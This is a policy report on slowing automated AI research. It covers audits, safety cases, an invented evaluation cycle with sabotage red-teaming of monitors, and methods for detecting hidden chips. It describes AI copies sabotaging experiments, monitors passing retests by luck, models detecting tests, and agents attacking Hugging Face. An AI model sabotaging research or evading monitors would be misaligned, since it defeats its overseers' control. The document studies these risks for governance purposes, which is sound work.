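Two fictional cases, which Claude drafted and the authors edited, illustrate the difference between failing and passing. In the first, a team has built software that automatically picks the best of many trial models. The team leader says the software ignores runs that stop early, but it actually fills in their missing scores with the median of the other runs. An unfinished model could therefore be picked, and nobody knows whether one has been, so the team fails. In the second, an engineer reruns a test after a strange result and cannot say what caused it. Her reasoning for trusting the new result is weak, but she knows what she did, what she left unresolved and why, so her team passes with advice to be more rigorous.

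Passing the audit therefore doesn't prove that the science is good, and the audit cannot replace tests of the model. It can, however, detect a team that has stopped following its own research. Nobody has yet tried it at a frontier company. Anthropic's terms for METR would also hinder it, because they exclude the models' architecture and the audit begins with architecture and design.

The evidence that people are losing track comes from public code. Bodkin and colleagues studied AI software projects from 224 organizations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the number of comments human reviewers made per thousand lines fell by more than half, both for code with signs of AI use and for code without. But the typical regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code, so reviewers may have written as many comments as before, spread over more lines. Among changes with no sign of AI use,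 the share that a person reviewed held steady at around 80%. The study is a reasonable warning about reviewers' attention, but it does not measure how well people understand the code, and companies' private code may look different.

The number of audits matters as much as the questions auditors ask. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. In the proposed pilot, two auditors would together complete about two audits a week, which allows four during the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted, 17 in 60 days and 25 in 90. If a tenth of projects would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure would be 34% in 14 days, 83% in 60 and 93% in 90. A two-week wait is too short for these audits unless auditors have been working throughout the cycle.

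### Developers' thresholds and safety cases

Companies have already written their own triggers for automated research. Anthropic's is a doubling in the pace of progress, and the company said in November that it had met this trigger. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model is "High" if, measured against 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it delivers a new generation of model in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. The High level calls for tighter security, and the Critical level calls for a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

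Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 defines its two levels differently. The first applies when AI has already sped up progress substantially compared with the past, and the second when a model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost.

Thresholds based on the observed pace of progress are crossed only after progress has accelerated. OpenAI's example of a fivefold speedup is a new model generation every four weeks. If OpenAI needed three months at that pace to confirm the speedup, it would have built three more generations before stopping. Capability tests are less certain but give results sooner, so they are the better trigger for a rule about the next cycle. Bodkin and colleagues add that OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on how far they have automated research, but neither has said what value would make it stop.

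OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that developers make a safety case before frontier training runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. A developer might claim that its model could not sabotage the training run unnoticed. It would support the claim with results from red-teaming its oversight, and list its assumptions, such as that the model did not realize it was being tested. The safety case could conveniently be reviewed when developers save copies of the unfinished model, as they regularly do during training.

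Requiring a safety case reverses the burden of proof. Under a threshold, work continues until a test gives a bad result, whereas a safety case must persuade a judge before work can continue. The effect depends on who judges the case. If the developer does, the requirement adds little to current practice. A strict outside judge might approve nothing, because no one has yet demonstrated a safety case that relies on controls to contain a powerful model with bad intentions, as Bodkin and colleagues observe. They would require human oversight of self-improvement until a strong case exists.

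### One cycle, with invented numbers

The table shows one cycle under a combined rule for the company with 500,000 chips. All the results, pass marks and dates are invented. The rule imposes a 60-day wait on each new model. After that, it requires an evaluation when the company has spent 90 days or 500 million H100-hours on capabilities research, or has gained 15 points on a set of 100 research tasks, whichever comes first.

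| Day | What happens | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Model A finishes training. It completes 62 of the 100 tasks; its predecessor managed 41. | Bars A from capabilities research |
| 10 | Evaluators tell copies of A to sabotage 200 experiments. The company's monitors catch 188. | Fails the company, which needed 190 |
| 24 | With better monitors, the company catches 194 of 200 new attempts. | Passes A, but the 60-day wait goes on |
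| 60 | Staff put A to work on the next model. | Starts counting |
| 108 | A small trial model that uses A's changes completes 78 tasks. | Orders an evaluation, because the gain is 16 points |
| 115 | The trial model writes insecure code on 31 of 500 harmless tasks, compared with 12 for A. In an audit, nobody can explain a change that an agent made to the training data. | Forbids the large training run |
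| 134 | The team traces the fault to that change, removes it and retrains the trial model, which now writes insecure code on 11 tasks. | Allows the large training run |
| 230 | Model B finishes training. | Bars B from capabilities research |

On day 108 the company had spent only 48 days and about 380 million H100-hours on capabilities research, so neither the calendar limit nor the compute limit would have triggered an evaluation in time to catch the change. Under a rule tied to release, evaluators would have first examined the fault in the finished Model B, when fixing it might mean retraining the model.

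The failure on day 10 does not delay the company, because it repairs its monitors during the wait. The failure on day 115 delays it, because 26 days pass between the trigger and permission to continue.

The retest on day 24 gives monitors that fall short of the standard a second chance to pass by luck. Monitors that really catch 94% of sabotage attempts would reach the pass mark of 190 about a third of the time. Given two tries and no repairs, they would pass more than half the time. A rule should therefore limit retests or raise the pass mark with each one, and evaluators should use new sabotage attempts every time.

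### The cost of waiting

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so he has to count delay as a loss. The previous model keeps working during the wait, though, which reduces the loss. If it is half as productive as the new one, a 60-day wait loses the equivalent of 30 days of the new model's work.

The loss of competitive ground is a stronger objection. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in a field where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A legal duty on every US developer would leave their order roughly unchanged, but it would shrink their lead over Chinese models, which Amodei puts at six to twelve months at most. With two cycles a year, a 60-day wait in each would total four months.

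Some critics think the plan gives officials too much power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss how to align the regulator who could block it. He also expects the largest companies to write rules that keep out smaller ones. A threshold high enough to cover only frontier models would protect most newcomers, but a regulator who could extend a wait would still need clear grounds for doing so, and companies would need a right of appeal. Representative Greg Casar thinks the plan is too weak and wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

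Elon Musk supported pacing but expected research to continue at much the same speed, and he suggested that companies withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would leave the self-improvement cycle unchanged. Anthropic's wait does affect the cycle, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that it could grow longer over time. Amodei argues that an extra year or two of alignment research would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Waits of two or three months would take many cycles to add up to that much time.

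### Finding enough evaluators

A law could require all these tests long before anyone could carry them out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns of requirements that rely on measures of self-improvement and certified assessors, neither of which exists, and predicts that developing them will take years. Tests are also less reliable than a pass mark suggests, as outside evaluators admit.

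The main difficulty in staffing comprehension audits would be recruiting people with enough expertise, rather than the number needed. The proposed pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or about 45 hours per audit, and about 150 hours of the company's time. At that rate, 25 audits a quarter at each of five companies would keep about a dozen auditors busy full time. But each auditor would need to know as much as the researchers they question, and the companies can pay such people far more than a nonprofit can. Capability tests, security checks and red-teaming would require additional staff.

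Evaluators may also hesitate to fail a customer, because they depend on a few companies for access and often for income. Bodkin and colleagues favor mandatory outside audits in which the company does not choose its auditor. A levy on frontier developers, paid to a public body that assigned the evaluators, would also stop companies from paying their evaluators directly. Until there are enough qualified evaluators, a regulator could start with the few companies whose models do the most AI research and require one evaluation before each new frontier model is used for that research.

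## The case against binding international rules

The shortage of evaluators is one reason to hold back from binding rules, and critics offer others, though they disagree among themselves. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the US government to build the tools for a slowdown before deciding whether to have one. The policy writer Dean Ball doubts that officials could write good standards now and would rather have private bodies check companies' claims. President Trump puts American leadership first and rejects global regulation outright. China's government supports international rules but objects to calls for a slowdown.

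### Preparing for a slowdown without choosing one

In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written for IFP, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) assessed the claims behind the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. They found good evidence that AI is taking over more research, but much weaker evidence on how much this speeds up progress or how dangerous it would be. As of August 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, saw no recent acceleration in its own benchmarks. IFP concluded that the risks justified preparation but not yet a slowdown. It also feared that without preparation, politicians would respond to an accident with a crude measure such as a ban on new data centers.

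METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. This weakens part of the case against binding rules but does not overturn it, because IFP would support slowing down only if the risk were severe, and faster progress alone would not meet that condition.

IFP thinks any policy adopted now should meet five criteria:

1. It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
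2. It slows the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
3. It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely.
4. It does not systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
5. It does not create a regulator that people are likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

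The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues fails the third test because its ban on nearly all large training runs would be very expensive if superintelligence turned out to be far off. Anthropic's voluntary six-week delay does badly on the fourth because no competitor has to match it. A chip register does better. IFP recommends a national one, for which the Bureau of Industry and Security would collect chipmakers' customer records to keep chips away from untrusted buyers and support later verification.

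IFP would support pacing only past a threshold of severe risk, when the government would encourage companies to move chips and staff to customers, new applications, safety work or society's defenses. AI might still improve much faster than it does today. IFP gives some examples of thresholds, though it does not propose adopting them:

- An AI system finds an efficient way to break a major encryption system, such as RSA or AES.
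- Someone uses AI to design and make an effective biological weapon with less than a set investment in commercially available equipment.
- Misaligned AI causes more than a set amount of harm over some period.
- Models improve faster than a set rate.

AI would reach the first three thresholds only once the danger had arrived. Crossing a threshold also would not require anyone to act. The government would consider moving resources, and IFP does not ask the government or companies to commit to a particular plan beforehand. That leaves room for judgment, but a rival company or country deciding whether to slow down too could not rely on a crossed threshold to lead to action.

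### What IFP would do now

IFP wants companies to publish five kinds of information:

- general progress in AI;
- how well AI performs research tasks;
- how far each company has automated its own research;
- how it manages the risks, including any incidents;
- the documents that set out how its models should behave.

It would have Congress compel disclosure only of the last two. One bill it discusses, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those during internal use. According to IFP, neither California's SB 53 nor New York's similar RAISE Act would have forced OpenAI to disclose that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

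The weakness is that the voluntary part includes the figures that would best show whether a threshold was near. IFP's plans for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's office for AI testing, would partly make up for this. The center would have a budget of at least $84 million a year and could place staff inside AI companies.

IFP argues that an international agreement made today would have to rely on large-scale inspections or on shutting down data centers, so pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing." Better verification tools would allow narrower limits, but by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide work on them. IFP therefore proposes a consortium of government, industry and philanthropy to fund prototypes, lend out hardware and build a pilot data center whose work outsiders could verify.

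The consortium would also run a cheating contest. Teams from AI companies or government institutes would each get a small cluster with less than a megawatt of power and agree to mock rules, such as one that lets them run models but not train them. Prizes would go to teams that broke the rules undetected and to teams that proved another had cheated. IFP concedes that no contest could match what a national intelligence service might do against a real agreement. Even so, the contest would produce evidence that both treaty supporters and skeptics need, for much less than a frontier training run costs.

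IFP proposes using the new US–China dialogue to develop shared guidelines for automated research and discuss which verification methods each side would use. It also proposes that the ten members of an international network of AI institutes do similar work with other countries that have such institutes, including China. But IFP also wants much tighter export controls on chips and chip-making equipment. It estimates that the US leads China by about eight months and thinks policy could, in the best case, extend that lead to more than two years. A longer lead might give American negotiators more leverage, but it would also give Chinese officials a reason to see the talks as part of an effort to hold China back.

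Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 468* (2026) that the recommendations would give countries, especially the United States, more options. People who want a treaty and people who doubt one will ever be necessary could both support most of the recommendations.

### Doubts about writing standards now

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, also wants preparation but is more skeptical of government rules. He does expect automated research to speed up AI progress. In his February 2026 essay, he described a range of possible effects. At the low end, a noticeably better model would arrive every one or two months, instead of every three or four as at the time. At the high end, superintelligence would arrive within a couple of years of the work starting in earnest.

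Ball nevertheless opposed setting standards for the safety of frontier models, the security of AI companies or the testing of AI built by other AI. He considered these subjects important but doubted that officials could design good standards for them, and thought that trying would probably make companies' practices worse. He also expected advanced AI to change what standards could achieve and what people would want from them. Ball was writing about US policy, but his argument is stronger against a treaty, because many governments would have to agree before anyone could correct a mistake.

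The main difficulty for this argument is his own forecast that better models will arrive every one or two months. At that rate, six to twelve of them would arrive while a government waited a year to learn more. Knowledge would have to improve very quickly for the wait to be worthwhile.

Ball's alternative draws on financial auditing. Investors trust a public company's accounts because private auditors check them against standards written by a private nonprofit that a federal agency oversees. He estimates that audit fees average less than 0.1% of a public company's revenue. AI has no equivalent system. SB 53 requires developers to publish and follow safety policies, but nobody routinely checks that they do. Within a day of GPT-5.3-Codex's release, a group called The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law, and no trusted body existed to settle the dispute.

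He would create private organizations, overseen by the federal government, to check whether companies keep their safety promises. These organizations could also help write technical standards and report to the government on the effects of automated research. This would not need a new law. An insurer could refuse to cover a developer for some kinds of liability unless the developer passed verification. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) develops a similar idea in more detail, with four levels of assurance ranging from a short audit to continuous checks designed to withstand deception.

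Ball lists several ways his plan could fail. Verification could cost too much for new companies. The industry could capture the verifiers, or the verifiers could join it in lobbying for rules that keep out newcomers. The process could also become box-checking. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects mainly to developers choosing who verifies them. When private bodies compete to certify developers, a developer can look for a lenient one. Anthropic chose a business partner as its first embedded evaluator, which shows that this worry is realistic. Assigning verifiers, as Bodkin and colleagues suggest for audits, would remove much of the problem.

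Ball disclosed that he advised two organizations in this field and held a small stake in an AI insurance startup. He has since joined OpenAI to build a policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. These ties don't refute his argument, but the organizations he advised stand to gain from private verification, and it would cover OpenAI.

### Washington puts its lead first

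President Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," using his abbreviation for superintelligence, and added that the United States would not allow it. Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) also reports that he called the technology "almost completely good" but said its "bad elements" needed careful management.

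That was milder than his remarks in September, when he told Nvidia's chief executive that the idea of AI taking over was a "hoax" and that the United States must beat China, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. He did not say in Shenzhen how to manage the bad elements. He does not object to all international cooperation. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* notes that four days earlier the United States and nine partners had signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains. Three of those partners, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, had also signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September.

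The best argument for Trump's position is that the leading country would lose the most from a binding cap. The United States would give up an existing advantage in return for promises that, according to IFP, nobody can yet verify without very intrusive measures. Supporters of a treaty reply that a lead is worth little if the leading country loses control of what it builds. Someone who thinks loss of control is very unlikely has no reason to accept that reply, so the dispute is largely about how likely it is. The dispute also depends on values, since some people would accept a higher risk to everyone to avoid a world led by a rival power.

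### Beijing wants cooperation but not a slowdown

Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded on September 14 to Amodei's first call for pacing, saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* adds that the question he was answering also covered Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatened US national security, so Guo was rejecting that claim as well as the call for pacing.

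The next day he set out Beijing's position that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, and that governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to keep it from getting out of control. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that China emphasizes development and security equally and had just released a new version of its AI safety framework. At the APEC summit, President Xi Jinping called for China and the United States to coordinate on AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the ministry's account described no specific mechanism that the two leaders had agreed on.

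State media were harsher, with a Global Times editorial quoted by Mint accusing Amodei of trying to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies." The suspicion has some basis, because Amodei wants tighter export controls and a continued US lead. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reports that he has also said he wants to keep progress at a manageable pace, not halt it.

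Mint presents the Chinese and American responses as similar, but they differ on international rules. Trump opposes global regulation in principle. China says it wants global rules made through the UN, and objects to a slowdown promoted by American companies that also want to restrict its access to chips. None of these statements endorses or rules out a chip register or a cap on compute. They suggest that China would be more open to a register run by the UN than to one linked to export controls, such as Belfield's.

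### Rules fixed too early

All these critics could object that nobody knows enough to write lasting rules. Better algorithms, for example, would quickly make the draft treaty's compute limits obsolete. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold yearly saving in compute, but IFP cites an estimate of at least tenfold, on a broader measure that includes improvements made after the main training run. At the slower rate, a training run at the treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would in two years achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. At the faster rate, it would match a run of 10²⁶ FLOP today, the level at which President Biden's order required companies to report.

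Supporters answer that rules can change, as the draft treaty's emergency procedure allows. A register also depends less on predictions about which models are dangerous. Supporters argue that waiting is also risky. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer."

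Early experience with SB 53 and RAISE should provide some evidence about whether officials would write harmful standards. How to choose under uncertainty also depends partly on values. Ball worries more about a bad rule that governments cannot easily undo, while treaty supporters worry more about an irreversible catastrophe.

### Protection for the largest companies

Strict rules can protect companies that can afford to comply from smaller competitors. Suppose a developer needed 25 comprehension audits a quarter, each taking 45 hours of auditors' time at $300 an hour. The audits would cost $1.35 million a year. That is less than 0.003% of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion a year, but 13.5% for a startup that brings in $10 million.

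The usual reply is to exempt small developers. This works well for a register of large clusters or for evaluations of frontier models, but less well for the draft treaty, whose 16-H100 limit would cover startups and university laboratories. Supporters of Plan A add that pacing the leading companies and publishing their research would help smaller companies catch up. The disagreement is mostly factual, and the answer depends on where a rule sets its threshold and who pays for compliance.

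### Power in the registering body

A registry of who holds the world's AI chips could help a government decide who may use them. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 456*, summarizes an approach called "radical optionality," whose supporters are "basically convinced" that governments asserting control over AI development is a significant risk. They would not greatly expand emergency powers such as the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry, and they suggest that governments use only AI systems that follow the law. But they think private verification would still depend on technical expertise inside government, so Ball's plan would not remove the state entirely.

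Supporters of a register can limit its powers by letting each country keep its own records and by leaving decisions about chip access to a separate body. Those safeguards help, but Convergence Analysis predicts that a register would make later restrictions easier, which supports the critics. The stronger reply to the critics is that power could also become concentrated without any rules. If AI research accelerates, a company's internal models could become far more capable than any the public can use. IFP counts this among the main risks and compares it with earlier abuses of corporate power, such as the United Fruit Company's part in the 1950s coup in Guatemala.

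Evaluators could measure that gap between internal and public models. Whether such power is more dangerous in the hands of a government or a company depends on political values as well as evidence, and people under an authoritarian government may reasonably answer differently from people who can vote theirs out.

### Delayed benefits

Trump and IFP both stress the benefits faster AI could bring, such as economic growth and, in IFP's case, new cures. In a June 2026 passage quoted by Willison (2026), Ball argues that AI companies have only a few months after a release to earn high margins before competitors catch up, so every week of delay makes it harder to recover their costs. He also argues that nobody builds $100 billion data centers to serve only the hundred or so companies a government approves.

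This is a serious objection to rules that hold back public releases, but it has less force against limits on research inside a company. Dean and Larsen's reallocation would give customers more compute, and Amodei's proposed waits would restrict research use, not sales. The objection has more force against a treaty that stopped frontier training, because companies would eventually have no better models to sell.

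Economists could estimate the lost revenue, and researchers could improve forecasts of how much a delay would reduce the risk. But two people could agree that a one-year pause would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 5% to 4% and delay a cancer treatment by a year, and still disagree about whether to pause. One might oppose the pause because patients would die waiting for the treatment, while the other might support it because it would reduce the risk to everyone else, including people not yet born.

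## Could hidden chips and undeclared training be found?

A chip register, a compute cap and an audit of a company's chips all fail if the owner can hide other chips. The best evidence on how easy that is comes from smuggling. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but large numbers have still reached China.

### The scale of chip smuggling

Smugglers diverted an estimated 140,000 or so advanced chips to China in 2024, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The study modeled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in third countries. In the other, cloud companies set up as fronts buy large batches directly and pass some of the chips on. The researchers used a Monte Carlo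 simulation, which repeatedly picks a random plausible value for each unknown, such as the number of fronts, and calculates the total. The totals ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, and the estimate of about 140,000 is their median.

The inputs came mostly from news reports. As a rough check, the researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though the researchers called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Two years earlier, CNAS (2023) had predicted that smugglers could move thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year, well below the later median.

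The newest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is much higher, at 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, or roughly a third of China's AI compute. It blends two estimates, one based on chips that went missing from legitimate sales and the other on the black market inside China. Public allegations add up to nearly 300,000, and the rest depends heavily on how much smuggling goes unnoticed. The researchers assumed that reporters and investigators detect about a quarter of it, a figure influenced by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%.

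A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the size at which President Biden's order required a report, would need roughly 32,500 H100s running for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed, since each chip would perform about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in that time. The table shows how many clusters of this size the smuggled chips could fill. The figures for all three estimates come from Epoch AI's comparison.

| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents (90% range) | Clusters of 32,500 |
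|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 3 (0.4–18) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 5 (2–13) |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 14 (6–40) |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) | 20 (9–49) |

CNAS's figure is below 140,000 here because many of the chips were older and slower than an H100. The overlap among the three estimates is weaker confirmation than it looks because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024 and Epoch AI reused parts of CNAS's model.

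Smugglers also scatter their chips. One seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and hundreds of such batches in different cities can't easily train one large model. But some alleged schemes involved enough chips to train one. US prosecutors accuse people linked to the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Prosecutors allege that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025, but the indictment came only in 2026, which would have left time for at least two 90-day training runs.

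These figures count chips that got past American export controls, so they don't predict how many chips an international register would miss. Selling such chips is legal inside China, and if China joined a register, it could order the owners to declare them. But a government that wanted to cheat could also hide chips it had bought legally or made at home.

Plan A's supporters expect auditors to find 98.5% of existing chips. Epoch AI's median estimate implies that China had around 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If auditors missed 1.5% of those, about 30,000 would remain hidden, nearly enough for the training run in the example.

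### Records, signals and power

The cheapest check is to trace a random sample of chips from the maker to the data center through invoices, shipping documents and warehouse logs. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) assesses this among other methods that the US government could introduce within about a year. It rates the check's effectiveness as low because sellers can forge documents and many chips pass through a large network of small resellers.

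Sales records are more useful when someone compares them with a physical count. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia's survey of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. The gap gives investigators a place to start, though it does not prove smuggling.

Location verification can check where a chip is without a site visit. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into its hardware and returns it, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers over fiber within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometers away. Several servers in different places can narrow the area further. Belfield notes that this is harder to fake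 than a GPS position reported by the chip's owner or a location inferred from an internet address.

An owner can delay a reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away. Making a distant chip look close is harder, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that private high-speed lines could do it, presumably because they are faster than the internet routes a scheme might treat as normal. Someone who took over one of the timing servers could also falsify the results. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests checking the results against data on network infrastructure and, near sensitive borders, adding satellite links.

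Engineers have built a basic prototype of location verification for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own version, reportedly starting with its Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5–12.5 million a year for the servers, which is trivial for Nvidia. A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require some form of location verification on exported chips. But the method works only while a chip is installed and online. If a chip stops responding, its owner may have smuggled it, stored it or thrown it away, and even a response doesn't show what the chip is computing.

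Power readings might show how hard the chips at a known site are working, but the energy a chip uses for each operation depends on the number format, the data and the clock speed, all of which the operator controls. So an operator could run its declared work efficiently and use the electricity it saved for hidden work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested this on Nvidia A100s and found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on hidden computation. The limit became much tighter when inspectors could re-run the declared work under known conditions.

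Power use is also a clue to an undeclared site's location. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 H100s and their supporting equipment draw around 150 megawatts. At that rate, the 32,500 chips in the example would need nearly 50 megawatts, which is hard to hide from anyone with access to grid data. A run at the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP over the same 90 days would need only 325 chips and half a megawatt, as much as many ordinary industrial buildings use.

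Satellites could photograph a large site under construction, but they cannot show what happens inside it. Teague and colleagues found that even seabed data centers are easiest to spot in satellite images during construction or servicing, which requires special shipyards and cable-laying vessels. Heat from a running seabed site would rarely be detectable at the surface. They consider an underwater site less likely than one underground or disguised as an ordinary industrial building, mainly because large training runs need constant hands-on repairs.

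### Inspectors and informants

On-site inspectors can count chips, but they also need to know that the chips are real. The Supermicro indictment alleges that the defendants set up non-working replicas of servers they had already shipped to China, complete with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a US House committee similarly describes smugglers who knew an inspection was coming and copied the serial numbers of servers already in China.

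Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check that the equipment works. For more certainty, inspectors could have a running chip prove its identity with its secret key. Video inspections are cheaper, but a company could fake the footage with AI, so an auditor would give staff unpredictable instructions, such as to open a particular rack.

A more unusual method is for the US government to pick serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy or consulate. An owner whose chips were in another country would struggle to get them back in time. Data centers already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one study of 1,056 GPUs, so an occasional request would add little work. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective, but the government would first need a register of serial numbers to draw from.

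Random inspections work well against widespread cheating. If 2% of declared sites misreport, inspecting 100 sites at random would catch at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, provided inspectors always recognize a false report. If replicas and forged records fooled them half the time, the probability would fall to about 63%.

Random inspections are much less likely to catch cheating when only one site cheats. If there were 1,000 declared sites, 100 random inspections would have a 10% chance of including that site. One large data center is enough for a dangerous training run, so inspectors should visit the largest sites regularly and use random checks for the rest.

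The formula does not cover undeclared sites, however many inspections there are. The IAEA learned this in Iraq, where its routine inspections failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It later changed its approach to draw on a broad range of information about each country's nuclear capabilities. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors with access to company data and staff could make an unapproved training run as hard to hide as a plane taking off in front of an air-traffic controller. That is plausible at a known data center, but there would be no inspectors at a secret one.

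People who work on a secret project are among the few who could reveal it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists six separate ways to verify an agreement, including whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. These three need no new hardware, so governments could use them now. CNAS proposes rewards modeled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program, which has helped collect at least $7 billion in penalties since 2011.

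The chance that an insider reports a hidden site depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. Suppose 200 people work at the site and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. There is then an 87% chance that at least one of them does. If careful selection and fear of punishment cut each person's chance to 0.1%, the overall chance drops to 18%. Both rates are invented, and nobody has good data on the real ones, least of all for an authoritarian state.

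### Checking what a chip has computed

Inspectors who find a chip still need to know what it has been doing. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check training runs from records that the chips themselves keep:

1. At random moments, about once every ten days on average, the chip's built-in software copies the part of the model in its memory. It saves a hash of the copy, a short code that works like a fingerprint.
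2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and collect the hashes.
4. The developer supplies the transcript that matches each hash, and a secure procedure tests whether training as described would really have produced that part of the model.

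A genuine transcript would let inspectors work out how much compute the training run used and what kind of data went into it. They could also test the resulting model. If a developer could not produce a matching transcript, inspectors would treat that as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors do when a company refuses to show its financial records.

The number of chips to inspect depends on how many exist and how large a training run the rule allows. Shavit's formula is

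s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H/aTC)(1 − e^(−fTₘ)))] × Tₘ/T,

where s is the number of chips inspected in each period of Tₘ days, p is the desired chance of catching a violation, H is the limit in FLOP, a is the FLOP one chip can perform in a day, T is the length of the run in days, C is the number of chips and f is the number of snapshots per chip per day. With Shavit's values (a 90% chance, 30-day periods and f = 0.1), it simplifies to about 885 × C ÷ (H/a) inspections a year. The formula guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit.

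Shavit estimated that enforcing a limit of about 10²⁵ FLOP across 10 million future chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would require 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA's 280 in 2021. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. For that many chips, enforcing a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would take only about 17 inspectors, while enforcing the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ would take around 1,700. A lower cap therefore requires many more inspectors, even when only declared chips are counted.

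Inspectors might also catch a training run too late. Shavit's numbers are for catching a run within 30 days after it ends, and by then the developer could have copied the model. Inspectors could act earlier by setting a lower threshold and sampling continuously, but they would have to check more chips.

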